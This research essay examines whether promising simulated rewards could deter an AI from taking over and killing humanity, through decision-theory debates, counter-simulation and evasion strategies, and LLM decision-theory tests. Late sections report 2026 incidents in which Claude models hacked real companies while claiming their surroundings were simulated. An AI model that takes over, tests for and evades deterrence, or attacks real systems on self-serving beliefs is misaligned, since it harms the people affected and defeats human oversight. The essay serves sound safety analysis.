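An AI that wants as many survivors as possible benefits from the simulations even if it refuses to cooperate, because 250 more copies survive than would otherwise have existed, so the arrangement is an offer to it. An AI that cares about the share of its copies that survive would prefer that nobody ran the simulations, since the best it can do is hand over power to restore the share it would have had without them. Soares's objection applies to this second AI, which has good reason to adopt a policy of ignoring the simulators, provided they would then leave it alone.

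The winners could reduce the problem by guaranteeing survival to every simulated AI and offering extra rewards for mercy. Those rewards would have to be something the AI wanted besides survival, so an AI that wanted only to survive would have no reason to cooperate. Matolcsi mentions another exception, an AI so unhappy that it would rather not exist. He thinks it could refuse to give in because it might see any simulation of itself as a threat.

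### Simulations run by the other side

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on the proposal, argued that an AI that had wiped out humanity could run its own simulations of young AIs to reassure them that conquest was safe. The simulations would need only enough detail to fool an AI that had just taken over. The AI would also have a large advantage because it wins in many more worlds than humans do. If humans have a chance p of winning and would run s simulations, Bushnaq estimates that the AI needs only about sp/p′ of its own to keep its younger self roughly 1 − p′ confident that it can do as it likes. With a thousand human simulations and a 1 per cent chance of human success, ten thousand AI simulations would make the younger AI about 99.9 per cent confident.

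This is a serious problem if the AI acts on its credence and wants to survive. Suppose it follows SIA and CDT, and the humans run their thousand simulations on Matolcsi's terms, giving merciful copies a 50 per cent chance of survival and ruthless ones 25 per cent. A victorious AI runs opposing simulations in which ruthless copies survive and merciful ones do not. Three of them are enough to make the younger AI prefer ruthlessness. After that, each further simulation the AI runs cancels out about four hundred run by humans, because the loss world is 99 times as probable as the win world and the choice between mercy and ruthlessness changes the chance of survival four times as much in the AI's simulations.

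It is less clear that a victorious AI would run the simulations. If it still follows CDT after winning, it knows that it can no longer affect its earlier decision, so the simulations would waste computing power. Under EDT, a young AI's plan to run them might seem to be evidence that it was already in one, much as Adam's plan to have children seemed to be evidence of an approaching deer. Matolcsi considers an AI that conquers the universe and then grants eternal life to simulated copies of its younger self, but says he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy.

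Opposing simulations are much less effective against a paperclip maximiser, even one that acts on its credence. Simulations that offer no reward don't affect the maximiser's choice, as with the simulators of unknown aims. A victorious paperclip maximiser could offer planets to its ruthless copies, but it would have filled those planets with paperclips anyway. The copies care about the total number of paperclips, so the offer adds nothing they value.

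An AI that chooses by policy has no younger self to reassure, and Bushnaq himself doubted that a race to build simulations would be necessary. He argued that a sensible paperclip maximiser would choose the policy that led to the most paperclips, so only its chance of winning and the number of extra paperclips humans would give it should matter. He compared the situation to Alice and Bob, who might fight over a pie. If Bob would almost certainly lose, he can expect to negotiate only a small slice, and he can't enlarge it by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins. Bushnaq worried that humanity's slice might keep people alive for only a year instead of a billion years. Greenblatt replied that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to stop it from killing them.

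The question is then whether anyone would offer the AI more to destroy the Earth than humans would offer to save it. Soares expected competition from other AIs. For instance, an AI that wanted staples might turn two of its own planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turned one of its planets into staples. Matolcsi thought that AIs which value planets in proportion to their number would rarely outbid humans, and a simple calculation supports him. If the two AIs' worlds are equally probable, the staple maximiser will give less than one planet in exchange for one, while the paperclip maximiser wants more than one. If the paperclip maximiser's world is twice as probable, both figures double, so there is still no exchange rate at which both gain.

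Humans can do better because they want this particular planet. Matolcsi would give up a galaxy in the worlds where humans win to keep the Earth in those where they lose, and he expects few AIs elsewhere to have a comparable interest in it. Two AIs might still agree on something that served both their goals, such as an object that was both a paperclip and a corkscrew, but making it wouldn't require the Earth. Competitors with a special interest in humans would be more dangerous. Greenblatt mentions aliens who might offer a lot to use a conquered civilisation in their rituals. He adds that a stored human mind can be copied, so selling one copy to them needn't prevent the AI from selling another to someone kinder, but only one buyer can have the Earth.

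Other AIs could also reward conquest directly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the speculative possibility that some reward-seeking AIs would help with a takeover because they expected the AIs that later won to reward them for it. An AI that acts on such expectations could be swayed by offers of reward from anyone who can create enough copies of it. Greenblatt thought that if humans could win over an AI of this kind with simulations, many others could too, and their competing offers would raise the reward needed for its cooperation until no one could get it for less than it was worth.

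## How much the AI may take into account before choosing its policy

Every test for sparing humanity so far contains p, the probability that humans align their AI. The estimate of 1 per cent used so far leaves out whatever the AI observes, but a takeover AI could read the history of alignment research, examine its own code and experiment on smaller models. If it concludes that humans never had even a one in ten thousand chance, then ten planets for each of a thousand copies no longer make up for losing the Earth, whether it follows ADT or combines SIA with CDT. Its decision may therefore depend on whether it uses its estimate of p from before or after it studied this evidence.

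### Why the AI has to bind itself early

An AI that acts on its current credence can escape deterrence by learning more about p or about whether it is simulated. Suppose it runs a test that would expose all but one in a thousand simulations, and finds no sign of a simulation. Under SIA, its credence that it is simulated falls from 91 per cent to 1 per cent, so it takes the Earth.

Matolcsi's rule that any such test counts as a breach is meant to prevent this. The simulators would need the rule for an updateless AI too. In the example, a policy of sparing humanity without testing gains 100 planets in expectation and loses 0.99, for a net gain of 99.01. If the simulators tolerated tests, the AI could test first, spare humanity in the 999 simulations it recognised and take the Earth otherwise. That policy would gain 99.9 planets, and the real humans would lose their planet. Under the rule, copies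 that test forfeit their reward, so testing first gains the AI nothing in the simulations.

Matolcsi's examples of a breach include building successors clever enough to see through the deception, starting large-scale space colonisation, and running computations meant to strain the simulators' hardware. The AI may do all of these once it has bound itself to a policy, even though it will then probably grow more confident that it is real, since simulators have little reason to build such a large world.

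Stopping the AI from learning about p is harder. To bind itself reliably, the AI must make sure that its future versions and successors keep the restriction, which Matolcsi says amounts to solving alignment. He would let the AI take as long as it needs. But solving alignment would also teach the AI a lot about how hard the problem was for humans, so it may learn that p is tiny before it has finished binding itself.

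To address this, Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could make some simulated civilisations less competent than their own, so that an AI surrounded by careless humans would suspect that more careful ones existed outside the simulation. They could also interfere with a simulated AI's thinking so that it underestimated humanity's chances. A real AI that calculated a very low p would then have some reason to distrust its calculation. Matolcsi is not sure that tampering with a mind in this way would be ethical.

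In 2024, a contributor to LessWrong argued that an AI under test should refuse to revise its prior about whether it is simulated. Yudkowsky had estimated that a superintelligence surrounding the sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight, and had argued that it still wouldn't leave one. The contributor replied that the AI should assign a far higher probability than that to being tested on whether it would spare its creators. If it stopped acting as though it might be tested once it found evidence that it was real, it would fail the test, because an AI that does this in a simulation would also do it in the real world. It also couldn't safely revise its estimate in private, since simulators could inspect its computations.

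This is a good reason for the AI to decide how it will act before it investigates, but not to keep believing something that the evidence contradicts. It could lower its credence and keep the restriction. The argument also comes too late for an AI that follows CDT and has already established that it is real, because that AI knows that nobody is testing it.

### From coins to facts of logic

An updateless AI is supposed to keep to its policy without binding itself. In counterfactual mugging, it pays Omega $100 after the coin lands heads, because a policy of paying would have earned it $10,000 after tails. A real takeover AI is like the agent who has seen heads. If it is updateless, it gives up the Earth for rewards in a world where humans won, even if it has learned that they lost.

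Whether a training method works may be a mathematical fact, unlike the result of a coin flip, which could have gone either way. The code, data and random numbers used in training determine what the method produces, so a clever enough AI could work out the result. If the method fails, a world in which it works is as impossible as one in which 2 + 2 = 5. An AI that has proved that the method fails must then decide whether to keep counting rewards in the world where it works.

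Nesov proposed a version of counterfactual mugging that raises this question. Omega looks up a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it been even. Suppose the digit is 5. To find out whether you would have paid, Omega alters your program, replacing the result of its calculation of the digit with "even", and checks whether the altered program pays. Running the unaltered program wouldn't work, because it would calculate the digit and get 5.

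Dai objected that this has no objective answer. To find out what you would do if a coin landed heads, Omega only has to run your program with the input "heads". With a digit of pi, Omega has to alter something, and the result may depend on how it does so. It is also unclear what Omega should alter to find out what you would do if the number 1 were even. Dai also suggested a simpler reason to pay. If you calculate that the digit is even, you may be the altered program, so you should act as if you didn't know the digit's parity.

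The simulators may need to make the same kind of alteration. If their training method worked, a simulated AI that did the mathematics would discover this and realise that someone had staged its takeover. To keep it uncertain, they would have to plant the wrong answer in its mind, which is the kind of tampering that troubles Matolcsi. A real AI that proved the method hopeless could then suspect that its proof was planted. But an AI that distrusted its own proofs that much would also have reason to distrust the calculation that made the deal look worthwhile.

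*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* extends the updateless view to mathematical statements. An AI that gives even chances to an unknown digit, and is willing to bet on it, will want its later self to honour the bet. It must therefore keep its original probabilities for such statements and go on paying even when the answer has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

The essay takes up a puzzle of Dai's that resembles the takeover AI's deal. Because of a digit of pi, Omega has put a paperclip maximiser in charge of a universe that could contain either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been different, a staple maximiser would have been in charge of a universe better suited to paperclips. The staple maximiser now asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap if asked before they knew the digit. The paperclip maximiser has checked the digit and knows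 that the other universe could never have existed.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether to pay in such cases. One suggested deciding what an agent would do in an impossible situation by accepting whichever answer has the shorter proof. This works only if the fact in question is harder to prove than facts about the agent's behaviour. If it is as simple as 1 = 1, even a follower of CDT would have known it from the start and never committed to paying. By this standard, the takeover AI should honour the deal if humanity's failure was hard to foresee, but perhaps not if it was obvious.

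Another reader thought the agent shouldn't pay, because working out a digit of pi tells you which worlds were possible in the first place, which changes the value of the whole policy, while seeing how a coin landed tells you where you are among the possible worlds. But the two kinds of ignorance can be hard to separate. If the combination of a safe is the answer to a difficult sum, someone who can't do the sum also doesn't know what is in the safe, and it seems odd to treat these as different kinds of uncertainty.

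Omega could also cheat by looking up the digit first and offering only deals that lose you money. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* points out that an updateless agent therefore needs a prior over how Omega chose its question. For instance, low digits are more likely than high ones if Omega asks for the first digit of some enormous power, but not if it asks for a random digit of pi. Cheating is a less serious worry for the takeover AI, because nobody chose the difficulty of alignment in order to cheat it, and the humans make their promise while they are still unsure how difficult alignment is.

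### How far back to go

An AI that agrees to ignore some of what it knows still has to decide how much to ignore. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* considers two parties who plan to build an AI that serves them both. They could agree now on how much weight to give each party's goals, though the weights will probably look wrong once they know more. They could also leave the AI to set the weights later or, like the staple maximiser, bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

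An AI that chooses its policy using only what it knew at an earlier time can make more deals, because it rules out fewer worlds. But there seems to be no natural limit to how far back it should go, and an AI that went back far enough would have to take seriously a stranger's offer of a galaxy if 2 + 2 turned out to be 5. Two updateless agents might also fail to cooperate just because they fixed their priors at different times. If a takeover AI became updateless after proving that alignment was hopeless, it would honour deals only with the worlds it still thought possible, and the win world might not be among them.

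### Branches saved by luck

Soares argued that p might be far too small for the deal to work, even if people now give themselves a reasonable chance of success. His point depends on the difference between subjective uncertainty and the weight of quantum branches, which is the share of reality each branch makes up under the many-worlds interpretation.

Someone who gives humanity an even chance of surviving may not know whether alignment is easy enough for a civilisation to succeed despite poor planning or far too hard for ours. If it is too hard, humanity fails in nearly all the branches and survives only in those where a long series of lucky accidents saves it.

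Each accident with even odds that humanity needs to survive halves the weight of the branches where it does. If humanity needed 75 of them, the survivors would make up 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total, or about one part in 4 × 10²². Soares chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which the survivors would have to give up everything in their universe in exchange for a single star for the losers, not as an estimate of the true number.

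In the model, the winners' total offer must exceed (1 − p)c/p, which comes to the following for an AI that adds up what its copies gain:

| Value of p | Planets the winners must offer for the Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | about 4 × 10²² |

A billion planets would still be a tiny part of the reachable universe. But if sparing humanity delayed the AI by a year, and it lost a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach as a result, the winners would need ten reachable universes to compensate it at odds of one in a billion. Matolcsi agreed that the trade would be difficult at those odds.

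Soares's argument is strongest against an AI that updates. Suppose the AI starts with a 1 per cent credence that the training method works in every branch, and thinks that otherwise only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches succeed. With these credences, it expects to gain 100 planets and lose 0.99 by sparing humanity, as before. If it then proves that the method fails and updates on the proof, the expected reward falls to less than a billionth of a billionth of a planet. An updateless AI with a logical prior would still compare 100 with 0.99. Whether deterrence works in this case therefore depends on whether the AI should keep counting a world it now knows to be impossible.

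Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the outcome could be so firmly settled. Matolcsi at first thought Soares meant the last minute before someone switched the AI on, and agreed that luck would hardly matter by then. But Soares meant a period of years, and Matolcsi thought the world was too chaotic over five years for such odds. A nuclear attack on Taiwan, for example, could halt the development of computer chips.

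Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argued that Soares's own career was at odds with the claim. Greenblatt supposed that Soares was 35, and that a takeover would have been one in ten billion more likely if he had never been born. A chance quantum event could have led to a different child, so a small amount of luck 35 years ago would have changed the outcome in at least one branch in ten billion. Luck in the past ten years might have given Soares one more healthy week in a working life of twenty years, which on the same assumptions would change the outcome in about one branch in ten trillion. Both figures are far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi said that if luck mattered as little as Soares suggested, Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

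Soares replied that he works on the problem because he doesn't know which way the facts have settled it. He is trying to help in the worlds where effort makes a difference, even if ours isn't one of them. He agreed that 75 accidents would very likely have been enough if they had begun fifty years ago, because they would have changed who was born. He guessed that they wouldn't be enough if they began now, though he hadn't thought about it in detail.

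Greenblatt admitted that his calculation was messy because it averaged over different facts of logic, and this seems to be a gap. Soares might help a great deal if alignment is moderately hard and not at all if it is hopeless. The average could then be well above 2⁻⁷⁵ even though almost no branches succeed in the hopeless case, which a real takeover AI would probably find that it is in.

Matolcsi's better reply is that the winners needn't have split off from us recently. Civilisations that diverged two hundred years ago would do, as long as they were similar enough that a proposal made here was evidence of similar proposals there. Soares objected that people in a branch that split off last year would remember us and want to save us, but nearly all such branches would have failed too. In branches that split off long ago, more people would survive, but they would have far more doomed civilisations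 to choose from and less reason to care about ours. Matolcsi answered that the ratio of winners to losers is what matters. In the model, p already includes this ratio, since when p is 1 per cent there are ninety-nine losers for each winner to save.

Soares's argument about inaccurate guesses, which he withdrew while he and Matolcsi were drafting their bet, would have shrunk the AI's chance of being simulated by a second exponential factor. He said that if the simulators had to choose which takeover to simulate from 2ᴴ plausible ones, any particular AI should multiply its chance of being simulated by 2⁻ᴴ. Matolcsi answered that the same factor applies to the AI's chance of being real. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed, and each of these runs two simulations. An AI that knows only this should be two thirds confident that it is simulated. If it then learns the strength of gravity on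 its planet and the name of the person who built it, its credence stays at two thirds, because it could not have predicted these details whether it was real or simulated. Soares's concession removes the factor of 2⁻ᴴ, but p itself might still be as low as 2⁻⁷⁵.

### An insurance pool

Greenblatt proposed to avoid the problem by including other species. Many civilisations might expect to build powerful AI without knowing whether they are competent enough to control it. They would all benefit from an agreement that those who succeed will compensate the AIs of those who fail for sparing their makers. In his example, each civilisation initially puts its risk of an AI takeover at 50 per cent, but could find by further thought that the risk is either 99.99999 per cent or 0.0000001 per cent. Each would rather join the agreement before it finds out.

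If one in a thousand of these civilisations succeeded, p would be 0.001, no matter how small a share of humanity's own branches survived. With a thousand simulations offering ten planets each, an AI that follows ADT would weigh 10 planets for sparing its makers against 0.999 of a planet for not sparing them, and would spare them. The successful civilisations would usually be alien, and humanity would contribute by being willing to run such simulations for them if it succeeded.

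Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour, whom nobody would want in a cancer insurance pool. Greenblatt replied that the smoker should have joined at age ten. He imagined a society where everyone has a one in ten chance of becoming fabulously rich. If each person promised a millionth of any future fortune, the pool could provide excellent health insurance for those who stayed poor.

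Soares still thought that competent civilisations would be suspicious. Joining the pool requires them to decide without considering how competent they are, and he compared this to a contract that becomes void if you read the small print. A civilisation should agree only if the offer is worth more than the information it has to ignore. It might also have better uses for its insurance budget, such as paying off the AI that a reckless group of its citizens was most likely to build.

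A commenter on their exchange suggested a more exact rule for what to ignore. On this view, the trading partner would be the aligned AI that humanity might have built, not the present generation of humans. Other AIs could use all the physical facts about a civilisation's history up to some point, but not the logical facts that determine whether such a civilisation succeeds at alignment. They would treat its success like an unknown digit of pi, and would value whatever its AI offered according to the chance that this AI came to exist. This makes the pool coherent, but it works only for AIs that accept logical updatelessness.

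Soares's strongest objection was that the members might all fail together. Alignment might be so hard that every civilisation resembling ours loses, leaving the pool with no resources when its members needed them. Greenblatt thought this unlikely. Even in the worst tenth of the cases he could imagine, he expected more than one in a thousand of the civilisations that now seem about as competent as ours to survive, which he thought would be enough to save the others. Soares's most favourable figures were much less generous. If members pledged a millionth of their resources, one in a thousand survived, and the AIs demanded a thousand times as much to cover overhead and rival offers, humanity could expect about a trillionth of the universe. That is still an enormous number of planets, but only a ten-thousandth of what Matolcsi thinks the AI could lose from a year's delay.

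### Whether to keep a policy that no longer looks best

The pool, the promise and the AI's own policy all depend on someone later doing something that no longer benefits them. Soares thought that competent civilisations would do this even without having committed to it, because they wouldn't give their own branch special importance. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends updating in his work on EDT, questioned this kind of reasoning in an exchange with Dai under Matolcsi's post.

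Dai had said that people can't bind themselves to reward AIs in the distant future. DiGiovanni agreed, but asked why Dai expected his own future self to follow UDT when doing so no longer seemed to be in that self's interest. "I actually no longer fully endorse UDT," Dai replied. He still thought it was better than any other specific theory he knew, but it had many open problems, and someone might eventually replace it. If his future self followed something like UDT, it would be because that self thought it was right, not because of an earlier commitment. He was even more opposed to building UDT into AIs, because a consistently updateless AI might never give it up.

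DiGiovanni said that he cares only about the real world. He thinks the usual reason for acting as though one also cared about worlds that don't exist is that a rational agent should be consistent over time, and he sees no independent reason to accept that requirement. Dai found this position puzzling. If you care only about the real world and are sure that there is just one, your later self has the same aim as you and knows more about which world is real, so it seems strange that you would ever want to overrule it.

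DiGiovanni answered with the case of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him when you get there. In the desert, you are better off being someone who will pay, but once you are at the cash machine, you are better off keeping your money. Your later self knows more but can no longer gain anything from the driver's prediction, so the interests of your earlier and later selves can differ without either making a mistake.

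This answers Dai's puzzle and shows how an AI that cares only about the real world might still spare humanity. Before it knows whether humans succeeded, it has a reason to bind itself, just as the hitchhiker has a reason to promise payment while still in the desert. If it first considers the offer after proving that humans failed, it has no such reason in the separate-worlds case, because the win world isn't real. In the one-world case, the winners and their rewards are as real as the AI, so even an AI with DiGiovanni's values can count them, as long as it expects its choice to correlate with those of its simulated copies.

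## Which of these methods a takeover AI would use

People planning simulated takeovers can't choose how a takeover AI will reason, because its makers have already failed to shape it as they wished. The planners have to guess which method it will use, and their guess affects how many simulations they should run and how much they should offer the AI in each.

### What Matolcsi and his critics expect

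Matolcsi thought his critics were far too confident that the first AI to take over would follow UDT. He saw a decent chance that it would follow something like CDT, as he believed many people do, in which case a high probability of being simulated would sway it. One commenter doubted that people follow CDT, because they don't respond to threats as it recommends.

Matolcsi was hopeful partly because an AI open to such offers might think of a successful humanity before any other simulator. It would then make concessions to people first, even if it eventually lost a lot to other simulators.

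Soares replied that hoping for an AI with one precise flaw is no better than hoping for an aligned AI, because people have about as little ability to produce one as the other. The flaw would also have to last. An AI that began with CDT might replace it while working out how to bind itself, since that work includes deciding how its successors should reason.

This is a strong objection to any scheme that needs the AI to make a particular mistake, such as giving in to a threat of being switched off. It is a weaker objection to offering the AI planets, because that doesn't depend on a single mistake. In the earlier comparison of theories, an AI that wanted planets refused ten per copy only if it combined SSA with CDT.

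Greenblatt thought that if an AI were swayed by the number of its copies, many simulating civilisations would compete for it and its resources would end up spread among them, though humanity might still trade with them. Another commenter argued that such an AI would never manage a takeover, because others would learn to exploit it first.

The answer depends on who could exploit the AI before a takeover. At that stage, nobody can run convincing simulations of it in large numbers, but people can promise to run them later, which is all the proposal requires. Matolcsi includes an offer for this stage. If a simulated AI with modest goals chooses not to scheme and lets its developers train it to share human aims, the simulators will save a copy from before the training and reward that copy at least as well as an AI that takes over and then hands back power. A real AI with modest goals that takes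 over anyway has declined the offer, which is some evidence that promises about simulations don't influence it.

Other readers expected the AI to ignore simulation arguments altogether. One thought people were confused about anthropic reasoning and had no grounds for assuming an AI would share their confusion. On this view, developers would have to build the weakness in deliberately, and it would cause harm elsewhere. Another compared the discussion to particle physics before 2012, when researchers correctly expected to find the Higgs boson but wrongly expected to find other new particles with it. A superintelligence might likewise have surprising ideas about its place in reality, but not the particular ones people have written about.

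Matolcsi accepted that an AI might dismiss the idea of giving up a real planet for simulators it had never seen. He guessed that an AI with so little imagination would struggle to carry out a complicated takeover, but admitted that some shrewd politicians would never take such an argument seriously either.

### AIs that no promise could deter

Nelson had considered this problem in December 2007, when he listed ways in which an AI could turn out to be "deterrence-proof":

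- It destroys the world before it gets around to considering that it might be simulated.
- Its reasoning departs from ideal Bayesian reasoning in a way that makes it reject the possibility.
- Its makers are sure that their own world is real, and program this into it as an axiom.
- It develops through an evolutionary process in which acting as though the world is real proves useful, and the habit becomes fixed.
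- It follows something like EDT and decides to create many simulated copies of itself.
- Its goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or include a rule against letting anyone manipulate it, whether by reward or punishment.

Nelson considered the first four kinds of AI irrational in the sense that AIs in their position, real and simulated, would achieve their goals better on average if they all accepted that they might be simulated. But an AI that is irrational in this sense could still take over, and an AI could be of the first kind just because it was in a hurry.

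The last item contains two different problems. Matolcsi's planets could win over an AI that cared only about the world outside the simulation. No reward would work on an AI with a fixed rule against responding to rewards, even if following the rule meant losing everything else it wanted.

### What language models say about these problems

Language models are the nearest thing to evidence about how a future AI might reason, but their ordinary behaviour reveals little about their anthropic assumptions. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* points out that these assumptions affect what an agent does only in rare cases, when it makes predictions about a process tied to its own coming into existence. Training on everyday tasks would therefore do little to push a model towards SSA or SIA, and researchers have to ask models about such cases directly.

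Decision theory is easier to test. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do. They found that more capable models, both in general and at decision theory, were more likely to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The dataset's successor, DTBench, has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test understanding and have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40 per cent of them right. The other 130 have no agreed answer and measure whether a model's answers favour EDT or CDT.

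Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), also found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to EDT. If that trend continued, a takeover AI would be less likely to follow CDT than Matolcsi supposed. But training can also shift a model towards CDT. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got one point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got two points and the other lost one.

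The training compared sixteen attempts at a time, scoring each by its choice's average result against the other fifteen. If eight cooperated and eight defected, each cooperator averaged about −0.07 points and each defector about 1.07. Training strengthened whatever reasoning had scored above the group's average, so it favoured defection, although all sixteen would have scored higher if they had all cooperated than if they had all defected.

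The effect spread to abstract questions. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on games exactly like these, but training many AIs together could have a similar, weaker effect. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, each chose functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, all 100 times.

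What a model endorses may differ from what it does, so Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar its opponent was to itself, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and never at 100. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs rather than the common good, which suggests that many of them cooperated because they treated their own choice as evidence about their opponent's.

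This matters for deterrence because simulated copies of a takeover AI would also be imperfect. But the models may not have reasoned very carefully about correlation. Some cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and two responded to scores that were random noise. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal 2025 test, found another sign of shallow reasoning. In its pilot results, cooperating with a copy seemed less popular than taking one box, although the two problems have much the same structure.

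There is much less evidence about self-locating belief. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test in early 2026 of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven answered one third in the Sleeping Beauty case, as SIA recommends, and all took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then reduced the closed box's prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010, so even EDT recommends taking both. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok did the calculation correctly but still took one box.

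The tester also asked about a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Under the simplest version of EDT, you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the gene. All six models that answered chose to smoke. Together, the answers fit functional decision theory better than either EDT or CDT. A takeover AI that reasoned this way and wanted planets would probably accept Matolcsi's offer even without its answer of one third.

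This is weak evidence. The tester asked each question only a few times, and Claude sometimes changed its answer to one half after reading arguments for it. The models may also have been repeating the most common answers in their training data. Nobody seems to have published a test of the most important question here, which is whether a model's credence that it is simulated rises with the number of simulations it has been told about, and whether its choices change as a result.

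### Real systems that models called simulated

In several incidents in 2026, models said they were in a simulation when they were not. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In July, Anthropic had attributed the attacks mainly to an honest mistake about what was real. By September, it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

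The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of information it had received, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, this evidence raised the share of replays in which it said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of these replays, much as before. When told explicitly that the target was on the public internet, it no longer carried out the attack by its original route, but in 22 per cent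 of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The model showed less restraint when it said it believed its target wasn't real, but that belief doesn't seem to have been the main cause. In one replay, it gave a 5 per cent chance that the target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. It seems to have based its credence on its decision, whereas SSA and SIA are meant to supply a credence that guides the decision.

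The other cases were mixed. An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the internet was real, but it carried on in most replays from around that point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models' hacking abilities on simulated networks, reported a separate incident in its own testing of Mythos 5. It called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", and was still investigating when it published its account.

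Anthropic has since tested newer models in a simulated reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying that they were in a simulation. This time they were right, so the result can't show how they would treat a real system that they mistook for a simulation.

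A takeover AI's position would differ from that of the models in these incidents, which thought they were in an exercise that called for an attack and had been promised nothing for holding back. Mythos 5 sometimes noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. The deterrence proposal is meant to prevent this by making the better choice depend on whether the AI is in a simulation. The incidents therefore don't show that an AI would ignore simulators who rewarded mercy. They do support the older point that believing one is in a simulation restrains nobody unless it comes with a belief about what the simulation is for.

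They also suggest that deterrence could fail in a way the formulas for q leave out. If a takeover AI's plans influenced its credence, an AI that wanted to control the Earth would tend to conclude that it was real, or that its simulators admired conquest. It might be very confident of this and able to defend it at length.

It is hard to say how likely this is, because researchers can't yet read a model's beliefs reliably. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a discussion of Anthropic's July account, argues that it isn't even clear what it means for a language model to believe something. Anthropic found only weak evidence in Mythos 5's internals that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

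The incidents give developers a good reason to train models to treat every system as real unless they have proof that it isn't. This training would make today's models safer, but if it turned the rule into a fixed belief, it would produce the third kind of AI on Nelson's list.

### Training the belief in

Josef Habdank, an engineer at the technology company DXC, proposes the opposite in *A testable framework for AI alignment*. He would train AI systems to accept a worldview he calls Simulation Theology, in which a powerful being runs our universe as a simulation to train human minds for work outside it. In this worldview, an AI that harmed people, or merely kept them docile and alike, would spoil the training and give the being a reason to end the simulation.

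Habdank takes the idea from research on people with psychopathic traits, some of whom behave better if they believe a god is always watching. He argues that ordinary safety training teaches an AI to behave only while it thinks someone is checking, and that an AI with this belief would think someone was always checking.

Habdank's scheme offers the AI different terms from Matolcsi's. In Simulation Theology, only human minds can ever leave the simulation, so the AI can hope for nothing outside it and can lose only its survival and its work inside. Matolcsi's offer also rests on a promise that people could keep, while Habdank says he is engineering a belief for its effects and doesn't claim it is true. A capable AI might find out how it came to hold the belief and drop it. Habdank accepts that a superintelligence might reject the worldview in favour of a simpler one, or only pretend to believe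 it.

He has not reported any tests. He proposes four stages, in which researchers would first give existing models extra training on scenarios that involve the simulation's purpose, then search inside the models for the relevant concepts, then add the worldview to the written principles that guide a model's training, and finally include it from the start of training. In the first stage, they would measure honesty and look for references to the simulation's creator in the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation constantly, so such references would not be enough to show that the belief was restraining anything. A better test would be to vary how strongly a model believes in the creator and check whether it treats people differently.
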